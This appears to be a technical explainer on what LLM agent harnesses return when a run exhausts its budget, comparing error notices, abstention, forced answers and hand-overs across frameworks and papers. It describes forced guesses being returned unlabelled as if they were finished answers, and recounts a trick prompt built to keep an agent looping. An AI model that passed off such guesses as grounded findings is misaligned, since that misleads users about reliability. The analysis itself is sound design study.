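# Fallback answers in LLM systems: what is returned when the work cannot be finished

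## What a system can return when it cannot finish

A fallback is what a question-answering system returns when it has to stop before it has resolved the question. The systems covered here use large language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to write and answer questions in ordinary language. On its own, a model answers in one pass from what it learned in training. Many systems now run the model in a loop, where it writes out some reasoning, calls a tool such as a search engine, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has an answer. A model running in such a loop is called an agent. The harness is the ordinary program around the agent that passes on its tool calls, enforces limits and returns the output.

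Every loop needs a budget, which is a limit on its steps, tool calls, time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A run is unfinished if it hits that limit or loses its tools before it answers the question. The designer has to decide in advance what the user gets from an unfinished run. The harness can report an error, the model can say that it found no answer, or the harness can make the model answer with whatever information it has.

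### One question and the ways it can stay open

In an invented example, an agent is asked how old the architect of the Corran Road bridge was when the bridge opened. The agent reasons that it needs a name and two dates. It searches for the bridge and reads a local history page that names Edith Marlow as the architect and gives 1931 as the opening year. It then searches for her birth year. If a page gives 1893, the agent subtracts, answers 38, and the run finishes.

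Suppose no page gives the fact the agent is looking for. The agent can try obituaries, professional registers and other spellings, but each attempt uses up steps, tokens and time. It may reach its step limit, which Roitman (2026), in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, puts at 20 to 50 steps for a typical system. It may run out of tokens first, because each page it opens is added to the text the model must read at the next step, and a few long pages can fill the space available. Or it may run out of time, for example if the harness allows two minutes and one website is slow. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, has separate failure categories for reaching the step limit without a final answer, overflowing the model's context, and timing out.

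Other runs get stuck before their budget runs out, for example when a search returns nothing. *Talk to Right Specialists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends each question to specialist agents with their own document collections. It lists several possible causes of an empty result: no collection covers the matter, the question is vague or misspelt, or the documents are out of date. Each cause calls for a different next step. *HoosierHelp* (2026), a benchmark in which agents help people find social services, includes requests that no service fully matches. A good agent asks whether the person would relax the condition that rules everything out, then searches again with only that condition changed. Many agents instead treated the empty result as final, widened the search too far, or forgot conditions the person had already given. GPT-5.4 named the right service in 72.50%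 of the cases with a direct match and 55.83% of the cases without one. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller model, fell from 85.00% to 38.33%.

The tool may also be broken. Roitman's sample harness waits up to 30 seconds for a tool, then retries after a pause that doubles each time, and passes the model an error only if the retries fail. Retrying fixes a dropped connection but not a missing password.

An agent may also repeat itself, sending the same search and getting the same pages. Roitman's harness catches this by storing a fingerprint of every tool call (the tool's name plus the exact query) and stopping when the same fingerprint appears twice among the last five. This check misses an agent that rewords its query slightly each time, so he also suggests stopping a run whose state has not changed for several steps.

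Some loops have no working limit. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 repositories of agent code and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, even though the common agent frameworks offer limits. In one project, the loop continued as long as the model kept generating web search requests, and every search made the message history longer. The scanner finds only loops visible in the source code, so the true number is probably higher.

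A harness can apply a fallback only to a run it recognises as unfinished. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which sorts agent failures by type, lists both premature termination and step loops. An agent that stops early and writes a confident reply looks the same from the outside as one that finished.

### What the harness can send back

For the bridge question, with the opening year and the architect's name already in hand, the main choices look like this.

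| Fallback | Example reply | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed error notice | "Error: step limit reached." | Text the designer wrote beforehand |
| Abstention | "I could not find out how old the architect was." | The model or the harness |
| Partial report | "The bridge opened in 1931 and Edith Marlow designed it. I found no birth year for her." | Pages read during the run |
| Forced answer from the evidence | "She was about 36." | A page saying she qualified in 1919, plus a guess that she was then 24 |
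| Answer from memory | "She was 38." | The model's training |
| Hand-over to a person | "I have passed your question to a librarian, with the pages I found." | A human expert, later |

A fixed notice needs no further call to the model, so it works even when the model has failed, but it can still mislead the user. When Roitman's sample harness detects a loop, it returns a request for clarification, even though the user's original request may have been clear. When it reaches the step limit, it returns a notice that introduces "what I found so far", followed by the text of the model's last message. But that message was a request for another tool call, and its text may well be empty.

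A real partial report takes more work. Roitman wants it to cover what the agent got done, why it could not complete the task, and what the user could do about it. He also wants the state of the run saved so that work can resume. When the agent hands the task over to a person, he adds the original request word for word, the failed attempts, the condition that stopped the run, and the agent's suggestion, clearly labelled as a suggestion.

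A forced answer is a substantive answer that the model gives because the harness has ended its work and requires one. The table separates forced answers based on the evidence from those based on memory, but a real reply can mix the two in one sentence, taking 1931 from a web page and 1893 from training. The user may not be able to tell which source each came from.

Other fallbacks keep the work going. *LATTS* (2025), a method in which a checker accepts or rejects each step of a model's reasoning, offers four actions when every candidate step has been rejected: stop with a default reply such as "I don't know", take the best rejected candidate, go back one step, or start over. Going back and starting over postpone the decision, so the method limits how often they can happen.

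One system can reasonably use different fallbacks for different subjects. Wu and colleagues passed unresolved questions about Wikipedia topics to a model that answered from memory, as a cheap substitute for a human expert. For unresolved questions about news, they returned an explicit "unanswerable", because a fallback answer about recent events is more likely to be made up.

### Why designers want an answer every time

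There is a reasonable case for always answering, because an unfinished run often has most of the information it needs. Someone who is just curious about the bridge would probably prefer "about 36" to an apology, particularly after a two-minute wait.

Sometimes the recipient is another program, which cannot act on an apology. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) describes agents that choose how to restore electricity supply on a local grid. If the model returns nothing, malformed output, or an action outside the permitted set, the framework scores the candidate plans with a formula that engineers wrote in advance and picks the highest-scoring one. The formula adds credit for load restored and critical users reconnected, and subtracts for voltage and line-loading violations. The next program therefore always gets a valid plan. This is about as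 good as a guaranteed answer can be, but it requires a short list of permitted answers, which the bridge question does not have.

Benchmarks also favor systems that always answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that overall accuracy scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. A designer who compares two harnesses on overall accuracy will therefore pick the one that never abstains. Accuracy on the answered questions alone instead rewards abstaining too often. An agent that answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 999 would score 100%.

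A guaranteed answer can hide the failure. After an error notice the user knows to look elsewhere, but a forced answer appears in the same place and tone as a finished one. The fallback also receives the questions on which the search failed, and these tend to be harder. Qwen-Plus, the stronger of the two models that Wu and colleagues tested, answered 54.58% of questions correctly from memory on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one article. Its accuracy was only 45.37% on the HotpotQA questions that the specialist agents had left unresolved. The pattern does not always hold. A smaller model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, did slightly better on the unresolved questions from another benchmark than on the whole of it (29.60% against 25.99%). Still, a designer who estimates the quality of forced answers from the model's general accuracy will often guess too high.

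### Supported answers and correct answers

An answer is grounded if evidence from the run supports it, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a trade directory misprints Edith Marlow's birth year as 1895. An agent that finds the directory and answers 36 gives a grounded answer that is wrong. If it instead finds nothing and answers 38 from memory, its answer is correct but not grounded.

Wu and colleagues report both cases. When their system consulted only the single closest cluster of documents, the agents saw the documents they needed for 50.58% of the questions in Natural Questions, a standard question-answering benchmark, but Qwen-Plus answered 77.72% correctly. The 27-point gap is possible because the system answered from memory when the agents seemed unable to answer, and those answers were often right. On HotpotQA, when the system judged that the agents' evidence did answer the question,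 its answer was right 81.86% of the time, so nearly one in five of those answers was wrong despite passing a check for quoted evidence.

Support still matters to the user because it gives them something to check. They can open the trade directory, doubt it and look for a second source, whereas an answer from memory gives them no source to start from, whether it is right or not.

### What a forced answer is worth

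Three measures describe how a system answers. Coverage is the share of questions that get a substantive answer. Precision is the share of those answers that are correct. Researchers often report the share that is wrong instead, which they call selective risk. Calibration is how closely the system's confidence matches its accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

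Raising precision usually lowers coverage, since a system can become more precise by declining the questions it is least sure of. Better judgement about which answers to release can improve both. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to judge Qwen3-14B's answers to trivia questions. Coverage was 30.9% with this component and 20.2% with a filter based on the model's own confidence. The error rate among the released answers was 14.5% with the component and 23.0% with the filter.

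In a hypothetical example, a system receives 1,000 questions. It finishes 900 runs, and 90% of those answers are right, which gives 810 right answers and 90 wrong ones. The other 100 runs do not finish. If the harness forces answers from them, 40% are right, which adds 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 850 | 150 | 0 | 100% | 85% |
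| Abstain on unfinished runs | 810 | 90 | 100 | 90% | 90% |

Whether it is better to answer or abstain depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)c, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

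Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, traces the idea of abstaining to Chow's work in 1957 and 1970 on the "reject option", the choice to withhold a decision. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) with recasting it as a trade-off between error and coverage. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the formula in reverse, fixing the confidence a test demands and deriving the penalty from it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) calculates that penalties of 1, 3 and 4 points imply confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 80%.

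Applied to the invented system, the formula gives these totals.

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Break-even chance of being right | Always answer | Abstain on unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 850 | 810 |
| 2/3 | 40% | 750 | 750 |
| 1 | 50% | 700 | 720 |
| 3 | 75% | 400 | 540 |
| 9 | 90% | −500 | 0 |

When errors carry no penalty, always answering scores 40 points higher than abstaining. The policies tie when the penalty is two thirds of a point, and abstaining scores higher at any larger penalty. At a penalty of 9, even the finished runs, which are right 90% of the time, only break even. Roitman's advice on hand-overs matches two of these rows: a medical agent should escalate when its chance of success drops below 90%, while one that summarises content can tolerate 50%.

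Scoring an abstention at zero slightly favours abstaining, because a user who gets no answer still has to look for one. If we deduct a fifth of a point for each of the 100 abstentions, the total falls by 20, and at c = 1 the policies tie at 700. So the case for always answering is strongest where errors are easy to correct and the lack of an answer seriously inconveniences the user.

The invented rates are close to real ones. With Qwen-Plus on HotpotQA, Wu and colleagues' system answered 82.85% of questions from its agents' evidence, with a success rate of 81.86%, and the rest from memory, with a success rate of 45.37%. Per 1,000 questions and at c = 1, answering everything scores about 512, and abstaining where the evidence ran out scores about 528.

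All of this assumes that someone can tell forced answers from the answers of finished runs. A designer can, by grading a sample of forced answers. A user who sees only a stream of replies learns that 85% of them are right and trusts each one at that level, which is 5 points too low for finished runs and 45 points too high for forced answers. A system that attached "85% sure" to every reply would still count as perfectly calibrated, since 85% of the replies are right.

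The remedy is to label the forced answers. If users know that a reply came from a search that ended early, and that such replies are right 40% of the time, they can use their own value of c to decide whether to keep it. A user who deducts half a point for each error keeps the forced answers and scores 775 instead of 765, while one who deducts a full point ignores them and scores 720 instead of 700. The harness already records which runs it cut short, so adding the label takes almost no work.

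## Early designs: ReAct's switch to memory and LangChain's last call

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions. When it ran out of steps, the system had the model answer from memory instead. When a run ended unfinished in LangChain, an open-source library for building agents, the library returned an error notice by default but let developers choose one last call to the model.

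### A search, then a vote from memory

The ReAct agent ran on Google's PaLM-540B and had three actions. It could search for a Wikipedia page by name, which returned the page's first five sentences, or five similar titles if no such page existed. It could also look up the next sentence on the page that contained a given word or phrase, or finish with an answer. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept the search weak so that the model had to reason about what to look for. They tested the agent on HotpotQA and on FEVER, a benchmark in which the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or has too little information to settle it.

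The agent had 7 steps for a HotpotQA question and 5 for a FEVER claim. If it did not finish within that limit, the system asked the model again without the search tool. The model answered 21 times, writing out its reasoning each time, with enough randomness that the attempts differed. The system then returned the most common answer.

Yao and colleagues also tried the opposite order, with the 21 attempts first. If the most common answer got fewer than half the votes (10 or fewer), the system started the search loop, because the low agreement suggested that the model might lack the knowledge to answer.

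| Method | HotpotQA (% exactly matching the reference answer) | FEVER (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt from memory | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Vote over 21 attempts from memory | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Search loop alone | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Search loop, then the vote if unfinished | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote, then the search loop if no answer gets half the votes | 34.2 | 64.6 |

On HotpotQA, switching to memory raised the search loop's score by 7.7 points. Finished runs keep their answers under this rule, so the whole gain comes from unfinished ones. The scores don't measure how many wrong answers the switch added, because a wrong answer and a missing one both score zero. Memory seems to account for much of the combination's score, since the vote alone scored only 1.7 points lower. On FEVER, the switch to memory added just 1.1 points, and starting from memory worked better. Looking things up is more valuable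 there because supported and refuted claims can differ by a small detail.

Yao and colleagues found that allowing more steps did not help. Of the runs that ended in a correct answer, only 0.84% took all 7 steps on HotpotQA and 1.33% took all 5 on FEVER. An agent that was still searching at the limit was probably stuck. When the researchers read 50 failed HotpotQA runs by hand, they attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, which included agents that repeated the same thoughts and actions, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. Switching methods makes more sense than giving another step to an agent that keeps repeating itself.

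The switch discards whatever the search found. The prompt for the 21 attempts contains no searches or results, so the model starts again with only the question. Suppose the agent in the bridge example has already found that Edith Marlow was the architect and that the bridge opened in 1931. Each of the 21 attempts would still have to recall both facts, along with her birth year, and a majority might settle on a different architect. Yao and colleagues count it among ReAct's advantages that a reader can distinguish what the model looked up from what it already knew, but after the switch the answer relies entirely on what the model already knew.

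The switch also passes the question to a method that makes things up more often. In the hand-read sample, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model answered from memory and none of the failures in the search loop. Among correct answers, 14% of those from memory relied on something invented, compared with 6% of those from the search loop. These figures are for single attempts. A vote should remove some random errors, but it cannot remove a mistake that most attempts share.

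The vote did not need to be expensive. Both combinations matched the 21-attempt vote with only three to five attempts.

### A fixed notice or one more call

*ReAct Prompting*, the page that hosts code for the ReAct experiments, points to LangChain for using the method on other tasks. In an early version of LangChain's source code, an agent gets 15 steps by default, and a setting determines what it returns when they run out. The default, "force", returns a fixed sentence: "Agent stopped due to max iterations." The other value, "generate", produces a forced answer instead.

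1. The harness joins all the earlier steps in order, each with the model's thought, its tool request and the tool's result.
2. It adds the line "I now need to return a final answer based on the previous steps:".
3. It sends the question and this text to the model for one last reply.
4. If the reply contains a final answer in the expected format, the harness returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the whole reply.

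Unlike ReAct's switch, LangChain's last call keeps the evidence. For the bridge question, the model would have Marlow's name and the year 1931 in its context when it wrote its answer. The added line is in the first person and directly follows the model's earlier reasoning, so it reads like the model's next thought. It calls for an answer based on the previous steps but does not cover the case where those steps found nothing. Because of the procedure's last step, if the model responds with another search request, the user receives that request as the answer.

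LangChain's *Max Iterations*, a guide to the step limit, demonstrates both settings with a prompt written to keep an agent running forever. According to the prompt, the model's only tool is Jester, which works only after three calls, and anyone who says Jester is not a valid tool is lying. The question is just "foo". The agent actually has a search tool and a maths tool, and Jester does not exist.

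The guide limits the agent to two steps. The model calls Jester twice, and each time the harness returns a message that Jester is not a valid tool and that the model should try another. With "force", the user then sees the fixed notice, while "generate" returns "Jester is the tool to use for this question."

That reply repeats a claim from the user's prompt and contradicts both results the agent received, despite the added instruction to rely on the previous steps. Because the prompt is a trick, the example doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary questions, but it does expose a gap in the design. The "generate" code never checks whether any tool call succeeded, so it treats two failed calls the same as two useful pages.

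The calling program (the software that started the agent and receives its output) gets no warning either, because the harness returns a forced answer in the same field as a finished one, with no label. A developer who has asked for the list of steps along with the answer can tell the two apart by counting the steps. In the early code, a finished run has at most 14 recorded steps and a stopped run has exactly 15. The fixed notice is easier to spot, but a program that looks for its exact wording can break if the wording changes. In a more recent copy of the code on Supermodel Tools, the notice reads "Agent stopped due to iteration limit or time limit." The line that "generate" adds has not changed.

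Another LangChain agent handles the last call more strictly. According to Supermodel Tools, its version of "generate" gives the model no tools on the last call and raises an error if the model still tries to use one. This prevents a tool request from reaching the user as an answer, though the model can still invent an answer.

LangChain's current reference entry for *early_stopping_method* still lists both settings, "force" (the default) and "generate". They are now part of the langchain-classic package, and LangChain has published a guide to moving its older agents to LangGraph, a newer library.

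### Errors and forced answers in other frameworks

LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to collections of documents, has treated reaching the iteration limit as a program error. In *ReAct Agent Evaulation*, a thread on its community site, a developer was running an agent on a set of test questions when the entire run stopped with the message "Reached max iterations." The developer had expected the agent to "just stop and say it can't answer the question". Another member suggested raising the limit, but doubling it from 5 to 10 made no difference. The next suggestion was to write code that catches the error.

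Nobody can mistake an error for an answer, but here an error on one difficult question halted the whole evaluation. The code also compared the number of reasoning entries with the limit before checking whether the last entry was an answer, so a run that reached its answer on the last permitted entry would have failed too.

The smolagents library, from the AI company Hugging Face, forces an answer by default. Hugging Face's *Agents*, the reference for version 1.26.0, gives a default limit of 20 steps. When a run reaches that limit, the harness starts a new exchange with the model. The opening message says that an agent got stuck on a user's question and that the model must answer instead. The record of the run comes next, followed by the original task. LangChain's added line, by contrast, does not mention that the earlier attempt failed.

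The smolagents harness records when a run hits its limit. In a copy of the source code hosted on Hugging Face, the full result of a run includes a status of either "success" or "max_steps_error". By default, the calling program receives only the answer, so a developer has to request the full result to see the status.

The same code has two other consequences that a developer might not expect. The first is that the forced answer at the step limit skips the developer's answer checks. These are functions that test each answer before the agent may finish, for example to confirm that a reply contains a date. If an answer fails, the agent keeps working. An agent could therefore have every answer rejected for 20 steps and then return a similar one unchecked.

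The second arises when one agent calls another as a tool. The calling agent receives the other's answer in a report that leaves out the status, even if the developer has requested full results. An optional summary of the work can show that the run had trouble, but it is off by default. The calling agent may then treat a guess as fact and base further steps on it.

If the final call to the model fails, smolagents returns the error message in place of the answer. A program that only checks whether it received text would accept the error message.

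| Framework | Default at the step limit | Alternative | Can the calling program recognise a forced answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, older agents | Fixed notice | One last call to the model, using the earlier steps | Not directly; in the early code it can count the recorded steps if it asked for them |
| LlamaIndex, earlier ReAct agent | Error that stops the program | The developer catches the error and decides what to return | The framework does not force one |
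| Hugging Face's smolagents | One last call to the model, using the earlier steps | The same answer with a status attached | Yes, if the developer requests the full result |

The defaults matter because many developers never change them. Neither LangChain's default nor smolagents' produces a partial report. If the agent in the bridge example ran out of steps, a LangChain user would learn only that the agent had stopped, and would lose the name and date it had found. A smolagents user would probably get an age, with no indication that the search for a birth year had failed.

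### Two policies in one system

Wu and colleagues' system of specialist agents uses both approaches, answering unresolved Wikipedia questions from memory and returning "unanswerable" for news questions. They write that systems in practice usually either tell the user that the question is unanswerable and ask for a rephrasing or more context, or pass the question to a human expert, especially when the stakes are high. The general model that stands in for the expert on Wikipedia questions is an imperfect substitute, because a human expert can look something up or admit to not knowing, while the model's prompt requires it to settle on an answer of no more than 30 words.

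After each round, a checking model judges whether the specialists' replies are relevant, supported by quoted evidence and logically coherent. If no reply passes, or the system reaches its limit on rounds, it falls back to the general model to answer the question.

The system also keeps some of the evidence that ReAct's switch would discard. After a partly successful round, it rewrites the question to include what the agents have found. In one example, the question is where the director of the film *Rough Going* was born. The first round finds that Wally Van directed it but not where he was born, so the question becomes "Where was Wally Van born?" A second round found the answer. If it had failed, the general model could have received the shorter question. For the bridge question, it might get "How old was Edith Marlow in 1931?", which requires one fact from memory instead of three.

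Even with this help, many of the answers from memory were wrong. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another benchmark of questions that combine several facts, the system with Qwen-Plus sent about 21% of questions to the general model, which got 31.88% of them right. For every 100 questions, the fallback added about 7 right answers and 14 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. On HotpotQA, it added about 8 right answers and 9 wrong ones per 100 questions. These figures give a rough idea of how many wrong answers can come with a gain close to the 7.7 points that ReAct's switch added on the same benchmark, although the models and the marking were different.

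Wu and colleagues measured how often the system answered news questions that its articles could not settle. With Qwen-Plus and one specialist for each news outlet, such questions made up 0.93% of those the system treated as answerable, and overall accuracy was 84.75%. With the smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B, the figures were 4.91% and 71.91%.

These low rates call for some caution because each news question came with a label stating whether it was solvable, and Wu and colleagues write that they returned "unanswerable" for questions labelled unsolvable. If the system could see those labels, it would do worse on real questions, which have none. Wu and colleagues also chose between the two policies more by reasoning than by measurement. They give no results for the memory fallback on the news questions, so the number of errors that "unanswerable" prevented is unknown.

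## Forcing an answer from the evidence collected so far

LangChain's "generate" setting forces an answer from the steps of a single search, even if that search reached a dead end. In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe the Budget-Aware Value Tree (BAVT), a system that keeps several partial searches open at once. If BAVT runs out of budget before it has an answer, it answers from the most promising of them. They call this forced answer the budget backstop.

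### A tree of partial searches

BAVT has one budget for tool calls and another for the tokens the model writes. Its search forms a tree with the question at the root. Each step, such as a web search and its results, adds a node, and the system can return to any earlier node and try something else from there.

After each step, the same model acts as a critic, prompted to judge that step without trying to solve the question. The scale runs from 1 (a correct answer is impossible with the current information) to 10 (a correct answer is certain). The harness divides these scores by 10, so the question starts at 0.1. The critic reports only the change since the previous step, from −0.4 to +0.4, because models tend to be overconfident when they give their own work an absolute score.

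The score decides what the model does next:

- If the value did not rise, the model tries a different query or line of reasoning.
- If the value rose but is still below 0.8, the model takes one more step in the same direction.
- If the value is 0.8 or higher, the model answers.

For the bridge question, a page that names Edith Marlow and gives the opening year might raise the value from 0.1 to 0.5. From there, one search finds a register showing that she qualified in 1919, which raises that branch's value to 0.6. Another search, for an obituary, finds nothing, which lowers its branch's value to 0.4.

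The harness chooses which branch to continue at random, but it favours higher values. Each branch has a weight of V^(1/r), where V is its value and r is the share of the budget left. If the shares of tool calls and tokens differ, r is the smaller one. If the two branches above were the only candidates, their chances would be:

| Budget left (r) | Exponent (1/r) | Branch valued 0.6 | Branch valued 0.4 |
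|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 25% | 4 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 10 | 98% | 2% |

Early in the run, the weaker branch still has a reasonable chance of being explored, which is useful if the critic has scored it too low. Near the end, almost all the remaining effort goes to the stronger branch. If the model reaches an answer before the budget runs out, the search continues, and the harness eventually returns the answer with the highest value.

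### When the backstop fires

The backstop fires if the system has no answer when its tool calls run out or its tokens fall to 20% of the starting amount. That 20% leaves room to write the answer, and comes to 200 tokens on the smallest budget Li and colleagues tested, which was 1,000. The harness picks the unfinished branch with the highest value and tells the model to answer from it without calling any tools. In the bridge example, it would pick the branch with the register, and the model would have to guess how old Marlow was when she qualified.

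Li and colleagues write that this answer must rest only on the context and evidence gathered so far. The prompt they published includes the instruction "You MUST ANSWER NOW" and forbids tools, but it does not mention evidence, so a model that filled in Marlow's birth year from memory would still be following its instructions.

The trigger depends on the budget and on whether an answer exists, not on how good the evidence is. *AtlasNav* (2026), a system for searching document collections, used a similar rule based on cost in its tests. With GPT-5.6-Luna, for example, the harness prompted the agent to stop broadening its search and answer from the available evidence once a question had cost $0.65.

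BAVT's critic gives each branch a value that reflects the quality of its evidence. A value of 0.3 to 0.4 means that key facts are missing and several answers remain plausible, while 0.5 to 0.6 means that at least one major gap remains. When BAVT forces an answer from the 0.6 branch, the published algorithm copies the branch's value to the answer so that it can rank the answer against any others. It then returns the answer without the value, so the user isn't told about the gap. Some forced answers are better supported, because the last permitted search can raise a branch's value above 0.8 just as the tool calls run out.

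### Scores that include the forced answers

Li and colleagues tested BAVT on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, four benchmarks whose questions require combining several facts. They used two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, with budgets of 5, 10 and 20 tool calls and matching token limits. The baseline ran independent searches until it had used up the same budget, then returned the most common answer.

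With GPT-OSS-20B and 5 tool calls, BAVT's answers exactly matched the reference 33.8% of the time on average, compared with 19.4% for the baseline. The baseline needed 20 calls to reach 33.4%. BAVT did about as well with a quarter of the searches, which matters because search fees made up over 90% of the estimated cost. With Qwen3-30B, BAVT scored 38.6% at 5 calls, while the baseline scored 28.9% at 5 calls and 29.3% at 20.

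This gain depended on adding the critic and the budget-dependent weights to the tree. With GPT-OSS-20B and 10 calls, the baseline scored 26.8%, and a tree that chose branches at random scored 21.5%. Adding the critic raised the tree's score to 30.9%, and adding the budget-dependent weights raised it to 38.8%.

It is unclear how much the backstop contributed. Li and colleagues do not report, in the main text or the appendix, how often it was used or how many of its answers were right, and none of the partial versions they tested removed only the backstop. BAVT always produced an answer, whereas the baseline counted votes only from completed searches. Some of BAVT's lead at 5 calls may therefore come from guessing where the baseline had no answer, since exact-match scoring does not penalise wrong guesses.

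Another experiment gives a rough idea of how often a tight budget leads to forced answers. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. When limited to 10 tool calls, the agent ran out before answering on its own for 62 of 148 questions in one test set and 118 of 258 in a larger one. With a limit of 30 calls, these numbers fell to 3 and 11.

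The larger set also allows an estimate of how often the forced answers were correct. Accuracy at 10 calls was 63.6%, or about 164 correct answers, but only 140 runs had finished on their own. Even if all of those were correct, at least 24 of the 118 forced answers, about one in five, must have been correct too. If 90% of the finished runs were correct, about one in three forced answers would have been correct.

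### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues also prove that BAVT's probability of reaching a point that the critic scores at 0.8 or more gets arbitrarily close to 1 as the budget grows. The proof assumes that some path through the tree raises the critic's score by at least a fixed amount, δ, at every step, and that the number of candidate branches and the exponent in the weights are limited.

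The argument has three steps:

1. Climbing from 0.1 to 0.8 takes at most K steps along the good path. If δ is 0.1, K is 7.
2. Every candidate has some chance of selection, so the chance of continuing the good path never falls below a minimum, p. This minimum is (lowest value ÷ highest value) raised to the largest exponent, divided by the largest number of candidates.
3. After enough steps, the search will almost certainly have continued the good path K times. To keep the chance of failure below ε, it is enough to take (K + √(2K ln(1/ε)) + 2 ln(1/ε)) / p steps.

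BAVT's values range from 0.1 to 1. With at most ten candidates and a largest exponent of 5, which corresponds to 20% of the budget remaining, p is one in a million in the worst case, and a 95% guarantee would need about 19 million steps. A real search would probably need far fewer, but the theorem offers no useful assurance for a run with 5 to 20 tool calls.

Even with an unlimited budget, the theorem guarantees only that the critic will accept an answer. The critic is the same language model that runs the search, and it can be wrong. If it accepts the misprinted birth year in the trade directory, the wrong answer of 36 satisfies the guarantee. If no source gives her birth year, there may be no path of steady progress, in which case the theorem does not apply. The backstop exists for this situation, so the theorem does not guarantee the quality of the backstop's answers.

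### One line, with no room for doubt

*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller to BAVT's search. Before each step, ordinary code scores three options: search again, search for a specific missing link between facts, or answer. The score, called value of information, estimates how much an option would help per unit of budget. As the budget shrinks, further searching loses points, which favors answering. Extra rules block answers that seem premature.

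Their backstop prompt is stricter about evidence than the one published for BAVT. The model must use only the evidence it already has and must not speculate. If the evidence is incomplete, it should prefer "the most directly supported short answer". It must also reply with exactly one line in a fixed format, keep the answer as short as possible, and answer any yes/no question with exactly "yes" or "no".

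These instructions conflict when the evidence does not contain the answer. On the bridge question, "36" would be speculation. "1931" is short and well supported, but it answers a different question. The prompt gives the model no way to report that it found no birth year, and the format for yes/no questions rules out any expression of doubt.

Fang and colleagues use "abstention" to mean keeping an answer unedited. The system still returns an answer, so abstaining does not affect coverage. After the search, fixed rules compare the answer with a slightly edited version, such as "3,677 seated" in place of "3,677". If the edit looks risky, the system abstains and keeps the original. In one example, the system is asked whether Badly Drawn Boy or Wolf Alice has more instruments per person. It abstains because the comparison is still unresolved, and the user receives "Badly Drawn Boy".

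Fang and colleagues used much tighter budgets than Li and colleagues, ranging from one tool call and 100 output tokens to three calls and 500 tokens. With Qwen3-32B, the controller's average exact-match score was 35%, against 28% for BAVT. On the tightest budget, the controller scored between 9% and 15%, depending on the benchmark. A run that exceeded either limit counted as a failure even if its answer was right, so the harness must also leave room in the budget for the forced answer. Reserving 20% of the smallest token budget would leave 20 tokens for that answer.

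Most of the improvement came from better decisions during the search. With two calls and 300 tokens, removing the budget penalty cut the average score from 44% to 32%, slightly below BAVT's 33%. As with BAVT, the scores combine forced and voluntary answers, so we can't tell from them whether the stricter prompt made forced answers more reliable.

### Keeping track of missing evidence

Other systems record whether the agent found enough evidence. *Just-in-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents JAM, which searches stored conversations and documents for up to 20 rounds. After each round, the agent judges whether it has enough to answer. The median was 3 rounds on three of the four benchmarks and 6 on HotpotQA.

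Few searches reached a limit this high. The share was zero on LoCoMo and NarrativeQA, 0.40% on LongMemEval and 4.70% on HotpotQA. JAM ends these searches the same way as completed ones, by condensing the evidence and its sources so that a separate model can give a best-effort answer. The harness can detect that the agent never judged the evidence sufficient, but it handles the answer no differently.

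Yan and colleagues caution that an exhausted search can still lead to a correct answer, and that the evidence may be incomplete even when the agent judges it sufficient. In their LoCoMo results, no search ran out of rounds, so the agent had judged the evidence sufficient every time, yet GPT-4o-mini accepted only 79% of the answers when it marked them against the references. On NarrativeQA, which also had no exhausted searches, it accepted 68%. Some of these errors may come from the answering model misreading good evidence, but a warning label on exhausted searches would not have caught any of them.

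Jonnalagedda, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Schema Contracts*, describe an agent that can decline to answer. It searches tables and documents with the help of a schema, a map of the kinds of things the sources describe and how they connect. Before searching, it checks whether the names and dates in the question fall within what the sources cover. Afterwards, it compares its proposed answer with the evidence and multiplies three scores to get a confidence value:

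- **Link** is 1.0 if the search plan used one tool and lower if it combined several.
- **Node** measures how well the records match the conditions in the question, taking the weakest match. An exact match scores 1.0 and a partial text match 0.8.
- **Ground** measures support for the answer. It is 1.0 for an exact match with structured data, 0.9 for support from a passage, 0.7 for partial support and 0 for none.

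Suppose the question is when Marlow was born. If one tool finds a passage with the year, but the name in the record is only a partial match, confidence is 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If nothing supports the answer, confidence is zero whatever the other factors are. The agent then lists which tools failed and which it has not tried, and searches again. When it runs out of retries, it returns an empty answer with zero confidence.

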